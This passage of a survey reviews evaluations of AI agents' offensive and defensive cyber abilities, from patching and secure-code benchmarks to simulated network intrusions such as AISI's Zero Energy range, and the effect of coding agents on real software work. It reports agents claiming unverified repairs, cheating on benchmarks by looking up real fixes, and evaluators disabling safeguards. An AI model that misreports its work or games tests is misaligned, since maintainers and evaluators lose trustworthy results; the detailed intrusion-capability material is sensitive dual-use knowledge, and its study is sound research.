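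These rates are upper limits on the share of repairs that are complete. BountyBench generally checks each patch against one exploit, so a patch that blocks only that attack can pass. Shi and colleagues also saw agents claim that a repair worked without having verified it. A maintainer who relied on the agent's report would sometimes install a bad patch.

### Repairing flaws that nobody has pointed out

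In September 2026, Luo and colleagues reported results that appear to show the opposite. In SecProbe, the best agent, GLM-5.3, completed a full repair in 28.33% of the 353 tasks, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 26.06% and DeepSeek-V4 Pro with 24.93%. The other models were Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.7-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small 4. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so the results don't show what the strongest models of that month could do.

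Differences from BountyBench's tasks explain most of the gap. The agent receives a program with an average of 3.6 planted flaws and isn't told where they are. The evaluators grade its work only once, and it fails if any flaw remains or any required function stops working.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If an agent notices a fraction *n* of the flaws and correctly repairs a fraction *r* of those it notices, and if the flaws are independent, it completes a task with *k* flaws with probability

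(n × r)^k.

With *r* = 90%, as in BountyBench, *n* = 78% and *k* = 3.6, this comes to about 28%. So an agent could repair flaws as well as the best agents in BountyBench, notice nearly four in five, and still score no higher than the best agent in SecProbe. SecProbe doesn't report *n* and *r* separately, so this shows only that the two sets of results are compatible.

The partial scores support this reading, since the agents repaired a good deal but seldom everything. Before any repair, the programs scored 44.5 out of 100 on average, because they already did much of what they should. Kimi K3 raised the average to 76.43, the highest of any model, although GLM-5.3 completed more tasks.

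The low pass rates also partly reflect how Luo and colleagues made the tasks. AI agents wrote the programs and planted the flaws, and the system chose new tasks partly for how well they would distinguish between the models being tested. Tasks from ordinary projects might be easier or harder. But the tests were slightly too lenient, since experts judged eight of 100 passing patches incomplete.

### Code that works and code that is safe

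Agents also write a growing share of new software, so the flaws they introduce matter as much as those they repair. An early test, *BaxBench* (2025), had models write the server side of web applications and then attacked the results. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced correct programs 60% of the time. On average, the evaluators could break into more than half of each model's correct programs.

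*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to large existing projects. ("Vibe coding" means having an agent write software with little review of the code.) Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks, each based on a feature that human programmers had written with a vulnerability and later repaired. The researchers removed the feature and had an agent write it again from a description of what it should do. One set of tests checked whether the new code worked, and another checked whether it had the original vulnerability.

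Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8% of them. One agent wrote a password check for the web framework Django that worked but sometimes responded faster than it should, a flaw that ordinary login tests would not catch. An outsider could have used the difference in timing to learn which usernames existed.

More recent results come from Endor Labs, a software security company that runs a public ranking based on SusVibes. Its *Is AI coding safe?* reported in early 2026 that agents had learned to look up the real repair in a project's history, so the company added checks for cheating. Its *Recall, not reasoning* explains that the company later found further cheating and scoring errors and corrected its results. The 2026 rows below come from the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*.

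| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 (2026) | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 (2026) | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

The share of tasks with secure code has roughly doubled since 2025, so there has been some progress. But the share with code that works and is insecure has also grown, from about 45% with Sonnet 4 to 61% with GPT-5.5 in Cursor, because agents now finish more of what people ask for. Somebody who accepts whatever passes the functional tests would end up with more vulnerable features than before. (The two studies differ in their exact tasks and scoring, so small differences mean little.)

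The two rows for GPT-5.5 are the clearest sign that an agent can get better at writing working code without getting much better at writing secure code. The model's share of tasks with working code was 22 percentage points higher in Cursor than in Codex, but its share with secure code was only 1.6 points higher. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar pattern between generations of Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro is much better at programming than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that all the models they compared could solve, only 21.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

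Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken first place for both working and secure code, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. The two can improve together, but one can also improve without the other. *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (Watson, 2025) reports that when the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote secure code 72% of the time, while most other developers' models had barely improved. All the developers' models were getting better at programming in that period, which suggests that secure code depends on something more specific than general programming ability. Endor Labs and Veracode both sell security products and have an interest in reporting that AI code is unsafe, but their results agree with the academic ones.

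Zhao and colleagues' main test already included a general reminder about security, and adding further instructions helped little. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised the share of secure results from 11.8% to 15.1%. Asking the agent to identify the likely weaknesses itself raised that share to 14.5%, but the share of working code fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

These results don't show that agents write less secure code than people do. SusVibes consists entirely of features that human programmers first implemented insecurely, so those programmers would have scored zero.

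### What better programming brought with it

Shi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested three of the same models, each in its own developer's coding scaffold, so the steps can be compared directly using those models' results.

| Model | Repaired a flaw when given the crash | Found a flaw and caused a crash | Exploited a known flaw, of 898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 54 |
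| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% (66.3% without a spending limit) | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 12 |

GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost equal at repair, the step closest to ordinary programming. Opus 4.6 also nearly matches GPT-5.4 at finding flaws when spending is unlimited. Yet GPT-5.4 exploited more than three times as many flaws as either of the others. Some of this gap may not reflect skill, because Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after classing a flaw as unusable. But GPT-5.4 also lost some attempts because it refused them. A high score for repair, or even for finding flaws, is evidently not a reliable guide to how well a model can exploit them.

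General coding skill carries over most clearly to repairing known flaws, which takes the same tools and habits as other software repairs. In 2025, agents built for programming were good at this but could hardly find flaws at all. Coding skill, better reasoning and larger budgets probably all helped agents find and trigger flaws. The small models trained only on software repair did badly at these tasks, but Claude Opus 5 did well, and Anthropic says it was not deliberately trained for security.

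Coding skill alone improved exploitation much less. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 were both strong at programming but comparatively bad at exploitation, although Anthropic may have held back their ability. Coding skill may well still be necessary, since all the models that do well at exploitation are also strong at programming.

Writing secure code has benefited least, even though it is entirely a programming task. The most likely reason is that models practise on tests that check whether a feature works, and few check what an attacker could do with it. If so, developers could make models' code more secure by adding security tests to ordinary programming exercises, without teaching the models anything about exploits.

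## Attacking a whole network

In the tests of single flaws, agents worked on one program at a time and usually had its source code. An intruder who wants a company's research data has to move from machine to machine until they reach one with access to the data, and a working exploit may only get them into the first machine.

### How an intrusion differs from a coding task

A software engineering agent starts with access to all the project's files. It may have to search several hundred thousand lines to find a fault, as in SWE-bench, but nearly everything it needs is there. An agent attacking a network sees only how machines respond when it contacts them, and it often can't contact the inner ones until it controls a machine closer to them.

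In one task by Liu and colleagues, the agent has to break into the server that runs a company's internal wiki, recover a login for the wiki, and find a second login in its pages. That login opens the company's code repository, where the agent can read the source of another application, find a flaw in it and take over another machine. Only this last stage is much like the tests on single programs. Earlier, the agent has to realise that employees may have left passwords in a wiki, which takes more knowledge of offices than of code.

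Whether an attack succeeds often depends on which accounts can log in where, which machines trust each other and which passwords an administrator has reused. The agent has to infer these facts from scattered evidence rather than read them in code, and it has no test suite to confirm that it has understood them correctly.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in a network attack than in software engineering, where an agent that ruins a file can restore the old version. An attacking agent that crashes a server, or locks an account by trying wrong passwords, may lose its only way into the network, and it can't withdraw an alert that a defender has already seen.

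### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose an intrusion consists of n steps, the agent gets one attempt at each, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The agent then completes the intrusion with probability pⁿ. For 32 steps,

0.95³² ≈ 0.19 and 0.98³² ≈ 0.52.

Raising success per step from 95% to 98% therefore raises the completion rate from about 19% to 52%. At 99%, it would be 72%. A modest gain in general reliability, which could come from better training on ordinary software tasks, can look like a sudden jump in hacking ability.

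Real agents can usually retry a failed step, so their chance of getting past it is pass@k instead of pass@1. If p is 80% and the agent has one attempt per step, it completes a 32-step chain in fewer than one in a thousand runs. With three attempts per step, it gets past each step 99.2% of the time and completes the chain in 77% of runs. An agent can also improve its chances by abandoning a blocked route and looking for another.

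Retries don't help with a step that the agent doesn't know how to do. The agent will get stuck there in run after run, which violates the formula's assumption that steps are independent. An early mistake can also violate this assumption by spoiling several later steps. Completion rates can therefore be much higher or much lower than the formula predicts.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag tasks and later designed its own networks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the older tasks were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI arranges the machines, services and vulnerabilities in each network into a chain of attack steps, which begins when the attacker already has access to the network.

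The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from surveying it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones, complete runs | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
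| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not reported | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not reported | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6's result is weak evidence that its failures were not independent. A model that failed at random and averaged 16 steps would succeed at each step about 95% of the time and finish roughly 22% of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none. A model failing at random would do the same about 9% of the time, but the result also fits a model that keeps meeting the same obstacle.

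The newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as many runs as the first. Under the simple formula, this requires the success rate per step to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%. The difference could be luck, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But AISI also reports that the newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely.

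AISI had earlier reported that GPT-5.5 completed two runs out of ten, not three, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had similar average pass rates on isolated expert-level tasks, at 71.4% and 68.6%. Ten runs on a network are too few to show whether either model was better at combining such skills.

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower made up of ordinary office systems. The AI Security Institute pointed out that this failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

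By summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. These networks had no defenders or security software, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The institute had warned in April that such undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models.

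### Zero Energy

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder network and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test is meant to show whether a model can find and exploit a route through a company network where nobody has deliberately planted one. The designers had considered how attackers might proceed, and specialists had reviewed the design's security.

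Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives the fullest press description of the range, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users, computers and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run protective software.

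Each agent started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for any of the three sections. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. To prove it had succeeded, it had to recover the hash (the scrambled form that Windows stores) of the main administrator's password. It received no guidance on how to reach this goal.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
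|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A perfect score in 12 runs doesn't mean the model never fails, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12.

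A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, an easier network, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder, and the model never finished it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardened network for only about twice that amount.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most informative case, could nearly complete The Last Ones, a 32-step chain that experts had laid out, but never got through Zero Energy, a network with no such chain. Its results on The Last Ones were therefore a poor guide to how it would do on Zero Energy, probably because following a planted route and finding one are separate achievements.

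Irregular also found a large gap between the two generations on CyScenarioBench, its test of whether a model can carry out a full attack, including planning, adapting and recovering from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average, and GPT-6 Astra 59%. GPT-6 Astra's average is still far below its perfect record on Zero Energy, so its reliability depends a good deal on the scenario.

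In *Path to Astra*, one of two conditions for OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. Zero Energy comes close to testing this condition, except that its target was a simulation.

### Whether the agents were doing research

AISI describes the Astra models' work as original security research. According to the technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the agents "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built their own tools or repaired existing ones. The work drew on cryptography, the internal workings of operating systems and the analysis of protocols, the rules computers use to exchange messages. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges.

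Experimental security research broadly resembles the study of any unfamiliar system. A researcher who doesn't know how a service handles a certain kind of message can send two messages that differ in one respect and compare the responses. The comparison supports or rules out an explanation, which determines what to try next. Programmers track down intermittent bugs in much the same way, so practice at debugging may well have helped with this kind of research.

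GPT-6 Astra kept going for a median of nearly 43 hours and succeeded each time it could finish. By contrast, GPT-4 seldom switched to another type of attack in 2024, and the older agents that Kirgis and colleagues assigned to machine-learning research stopped with more than half their model budget left.

But the Astra agents had an advantage over those machine-learning agents. AISI had given them a definite goal, and a password hash is either right or wrong. They didn't have to choose a question worth asking or persuade a reviewer that the answer mattered. An attacker's explanation of how a service works also only has to be good enough to get past that service. It can be wrong in other respects and still lead to the hash, whereas a scientist would have to show that it holds elsewhere.

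Feedback is also much faster than in a laboratory. Zero Energy is decent evidence that agents can do the part of science that involves testing explanations against observations. It's much weaker evidence that they could run a laboratory or judge which discoveries are important.

The word "original" also needs qualifying. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up a published exploit, as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 of doing in 2024, but they could have drawn on techniques in their training data. AISI compared their behaviour with behaviour on its own earlier ranges, which is a lower standard than requiring a technique that no security specialist had used before.

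The result also can't show how much of this ability came from training on programming. Building or repairing a tool is ordinary software work, but OpenAI may also have trained the Astra models on security tasks, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What made the network easier

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, 2026), so customers using the public versions may get much less help.

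The most awkward problem was a misconfigured router, which let agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and domain controllers, the servers that check logins, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI said the models had in effect begun from "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no logins.

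AISI had not planted a route, but it had accidentally left part of one open by misconfiguring a router. AISI had reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, but a real intruder would also use a misconfigured router, and real companies have them too. Because the error meant the agents could skip a whole stage of the attack, the test shows little about whether they could have got past the outer machines.

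The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably tested on the same network with the same faulty router and still never succeeded. AISI plans to strengthen the separation between parts of the network and to test two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well in a simulated environment. One of them, Credential Guard, prevents other programs, including an attacker's, from reading login secrets held in a computer's memory. Turning it off may have made it easier to move between machines, but finding out would require repeating the test with it on. The systems also had no security updates from September 2026 onwards.

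Some of the other differences from real companies could have made the test harder. The network was small, with no employees to deceive and none of the neglected old machines that accumulate in a real organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the network may be more secure than many live ones. It also ran entirely on the company's own premises, so the test didn't cover the cloud services that most organisations rely on to manage logins. AISI expects that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the agents' results.

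The lack of human defenders is probably the largest gap. The protective software worked automatically, but no security team or other AI system was there to respond to a suspected attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15 hours, which would give an attentive team a lot of time to notice something.

A calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Take an agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts and can keep retrying. If nobody is watching, it always completes a 32-step chain in the end. If each failed attempt has a chance d of leading to a discovery that ends the attack, the agent completes the chain with probability

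(p / (p + (1 − p)d))³².

With p = 80%, this is 67% when d is 5% and 21% when d is 20%. Choosing the right action first could decide the outcome against a good security team, but it hardly matters without defenders, because failures then use up only time and tokens.

Zero Energy can't show whether agents have this kind of discipline. Haigh warned that its results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

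### A check from outside government

AgentCyberRange, by Liu and colleagues at Fudan University, provides an independent comparison, with more networks and some active defences. It simulates eight company networks with 156 internal machines in total, 113 of them decoys off the attack route. A separate part covers 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, including 18 zero-days and 36 flaws that the researchers planted deep inside the applications.

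Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold. GPT-5.5 in Codex came first on both parts.

| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Average of three runs | Solved in at least one of three runs | Average with detailed hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into web applications | 16.1% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
| Moving through a network from a first foothold | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the next-highest average on the network tasks, 15.0%, excluding 12 runs in which it refused to continue. The other models averaged between 5.7% and 13.0%.

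The hints help show whether agents failed for lack of information or lack of skill. For web applications, the detailed hints listed the vulnerable addresses and the kind of attack each was open to, which doubled the agent's success. Without hints, agents tended to stay near the starting page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from that page, but only 11% of those six away. Skill at reading code is less useful from the outside, where an agent can't search the source code for these deeper pages.

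Hints helped less inside the networks. The agent received a map of the network and details of its weaknesses, including specific vulnerabilities and where passwords had leaked, but it still completed fewer than half of the tasks. Knowing the weaknesses was evidently not enough, because the agent also had to use them in the right order and carry what it learned from one machine to the next.

Agents failed there in the task that began with the company wiki. They could break into the server but didn't search the wiki thoroughly, so they missed the login that led to the code store. They also wasted much of their effort on machines with no exploitable weakness. An experienced human tester would concentrate on machines that have exposed services or useful logins, or that give access to something valuable.

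The agents' performance varied a lot from run to run. Across three runs on the web applications, GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws but only 17 of them more than once. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, the same model also succeeded in some runs and failed in most.

Some of the networks also had antivirus software, decoy services that raise an alarm when someone interacts with them, and a simulated defender that reacted to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. When the antivirus software removed a malicious file, agents could alter it and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly interacted with the decoy services and left warnings in the logs. They adapted well to defenses that blocked them immediately, but badly to those that only recorded their actions, which often gave them no feedback.

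AgentCyberRange confirms AISI's assessment of the models from spring 2026, but it can't confirm the Zero Energy result because it didn't test either Astra model. It also stopped each run after two hours or 500 steps. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit would have turned all 12 of its successes into failures. Liu and colleagues have published their networks and the software for running them, so someone with access to Astra without its safeguards could repeat the test with a longer limit and count how often the model sets off the alarms.

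## From test scores to results in practice

Zero Energy had no security team to respond to an attack, and in SWE-bench no colleague has to review each patch before it goes into a product. Outside the tests, finished work is what matters, such as software that people use, repairs that last or, for an attacker, access to a real system. Software development has the best field data on whether better agents produce more finished work. Security has counts of discovered flaws and a few experiments with people. For science, the nearest equivalent is the judgement of reviewers, who rejected both of the agent-written papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

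### Twice as many changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the project. The company set no spending limits on AI tools. Its records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

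Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise may not be due to AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12% of the gain came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with continued use.

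The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the gain is 42% in the basic model, but 14% and 18% under two methods that compare adopters with developers who had not yet adopted. Neither of the lower figures is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, with gains closer to an upper bound than to an average.

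Three new Anthropic models came out during the study, so the researchers tried to test whether higher-scoring models lead to more finished work. They estimated the jump in output after each release, and after a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model appeared. The estimated jump was as large for the made-up release as for the real ones, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from the general rise in AI use.

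### Fewer releases than changes

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found clearer signs that better tools matter. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each AI user with someone similarly active a year earlier. The effects grew with each generation of tools and tracked the timing of major model launches, but the effects shrank at every stage between writing code and releasing a product. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

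| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The fairer comparison in this study is between a rise of about 140% in coding activity, leaving out agents that work alone, and a rise of 30% in releases. The usual summary includes those agents and gives 180% for coding activity, which slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software themselves.

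Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, A, with human effort, H. If both matter equally, the output of a stage is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/s.

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, so ρ is −3. The equal weights are only for illustration. Suppose A and H both start at 1, so Y is 1. If AI doubles A and H stays the same, Y rises only to about 1.21. Even an unlimited supply of code can't raise Y above 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. More code adds little at a stage where somebody still has to read it, test it and decide whether to release it.

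More releases also don't guarantee more use. The number of new applications rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. The new applications may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them, but the data don't show which. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

### Who reads the code

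At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after.

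Despite this, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. These measures are some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they would not reveal slower damage. Reviewers who approve changes without comment are probably also unlikely to catch flaws that don't stop a feature from working, such as Lunary's missing permission check.

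*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) supports part of this picture with data from 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", the study's term apparently for people who run many agents at once, was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, and later fell below 30%. AI therefore can't explain all of the difference between them and other programmers.

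Waiting for human review is therefore a large part of why better coding agents have produced only moderately more finished software. A company can remove this delay by letting AI approve changes, as this one increasingly did, but it then depends on the AI reviewer to catch the mistakes people would have caught.

### A surge in reported flaws

Finding flaws has a similar problem, because each report creates work for somebody else. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May.

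The timing suggests that the new model caused the surge, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using it. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on using them. One piece of evidence is the security startup AISLE's claim that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large project.

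Mozilla's searches for vulnerabilities in Firefox allow a rough comparison between two models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already searched the earlier version, so many of the 271 were probably flaws it had missed. But Anthropic doesn't say how much Mozilla spent on each search, and a longer search with Opus 4.6 might have found some of them too.

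Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new class of vulnerability. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, used it to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. The model could also combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped the team decide what to repair first. These are judgements by Anthropic's partners, not controlled comparisons, but they come from people who had to deal with the results.

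Epoch AI is less certain about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws than about its advantage in exploiting them. It thinks the advantage in finding flaws may consist mainly of fewer false alarms and better ranking. A fair test would give both models the same code and budget.

### The curl case

The least favorable result for Anthropic came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and, by Epoch AI's count, raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found.

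Later releases show that many flaws were left to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos finding turned up 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. Stenberg (2026), the lead maintainer, lists nine more security fixes in version 8.22.0 and announces another 22 for a release planned for 14 October. One of those 22 flaws was only the third that the project had rated high in severity since 2021.

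Together, these releases contain 49 security fixes, about a fifth of the total from the project's nearly 30-year history. Stenberg doesn't say which tools or people found the latest flaws, so they can't be credited to AI. But the search with Mythos Preview missed many flaws, so its single finding is weak evidence that curl was nearly free of them. The result better supports the conclusion that one search by one strong agent is not enough.

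The reports also took up the maintainers' time. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg wrote that such reports had crowded out other work. His separate post, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes mostly trivial AI findings about problems no user had ever run into. Eleven still needed fixing, and he was reconsidering whether curl should stay in the programme.

### How fast the repairs follow

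Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to the company's figures, few of the serious flaws had reached the end of the process by 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
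| Known to be repaired | 75 |

About 91% of the assessed flaws were real, which is a good result for an automatic search. But nearly a third of the real ones were less serious than the model had estimated, so a maintainer who relied on its ranking would spend time on the wrong repairs. (The 530 include some that Anthropic passed on without human assessment because the maintainers had asked for them directly.)

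Maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's public count for the same day, which lists 1,596 flaws of every severity reported in 281 projects and 97 known repairs. Subtracting the serious flaws leaves 22 repairs for 1,066 lesser ones, or about 2%. Maintainers evidently dealt with the serious ones first.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the small number of repairs strange and objects that Anthropic expects outsiders to trust figures they can't check. Anthropic had already explained that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that most of that period remained, and that some repairs appear without an announcement. This is a reasonable explanation for such an early count, but it doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy.

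Anthropic also concedes that there is a shortage of people. Several maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished repairs, it is too low, because it leaves out the hardest ones, which are still unfinished.

### Novices with chatbots, then with agents

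An attacker doesn't have to wait for a maintainer, but may lack the skill to use an AI model's help. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, at the request of the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of differing skill attempted security challenges, including three complete attack chains. The challenges covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half the participants could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

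Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack. Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skill. Most of the novices' gain came at the first few questions, where the models may have taught them the basics or encouraged them to continue.

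AI may have helped even though the result wasn't statistically significant. Suppose half the participants were novices and about 30% of them completed the easiest chain. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would then be about 20 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points. Refusals also reduced the benefit, since half of those with AI access had at least one request refused.

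The same research group then gave the challenges to an agent in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They used Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, models that were public in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The earlier participants, helped by a chatbot, had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that drew on no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

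This is strong evidence that the challenges no longer require a skilled person. But the newer models also worked as agents, while the 2025 models advised someone who had to understand the advice and type the commands. Testing the 2025 models as agents would show how much each change contributed.

No novices took part in the second study either. The paper infers that anyone who can install Claude Code could have done the same, which is plausible but untested. In one case, a model built on what a different model had already done to the target, so that attack may have been easier than it looked. The targets were also passive, whereas a novice who attacks a company has to avoid getting caught.

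### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested ten professionals and several agents on a university network with about 8,000 machines in use, instead of on practice targets. They looked for weaknesses with the university's permission. The researchers had built one of the scaffolds, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent sends out other agents to investigate and a separate module checks their findings. They ran two versions of it with different models and counted only the first ten hours of work.

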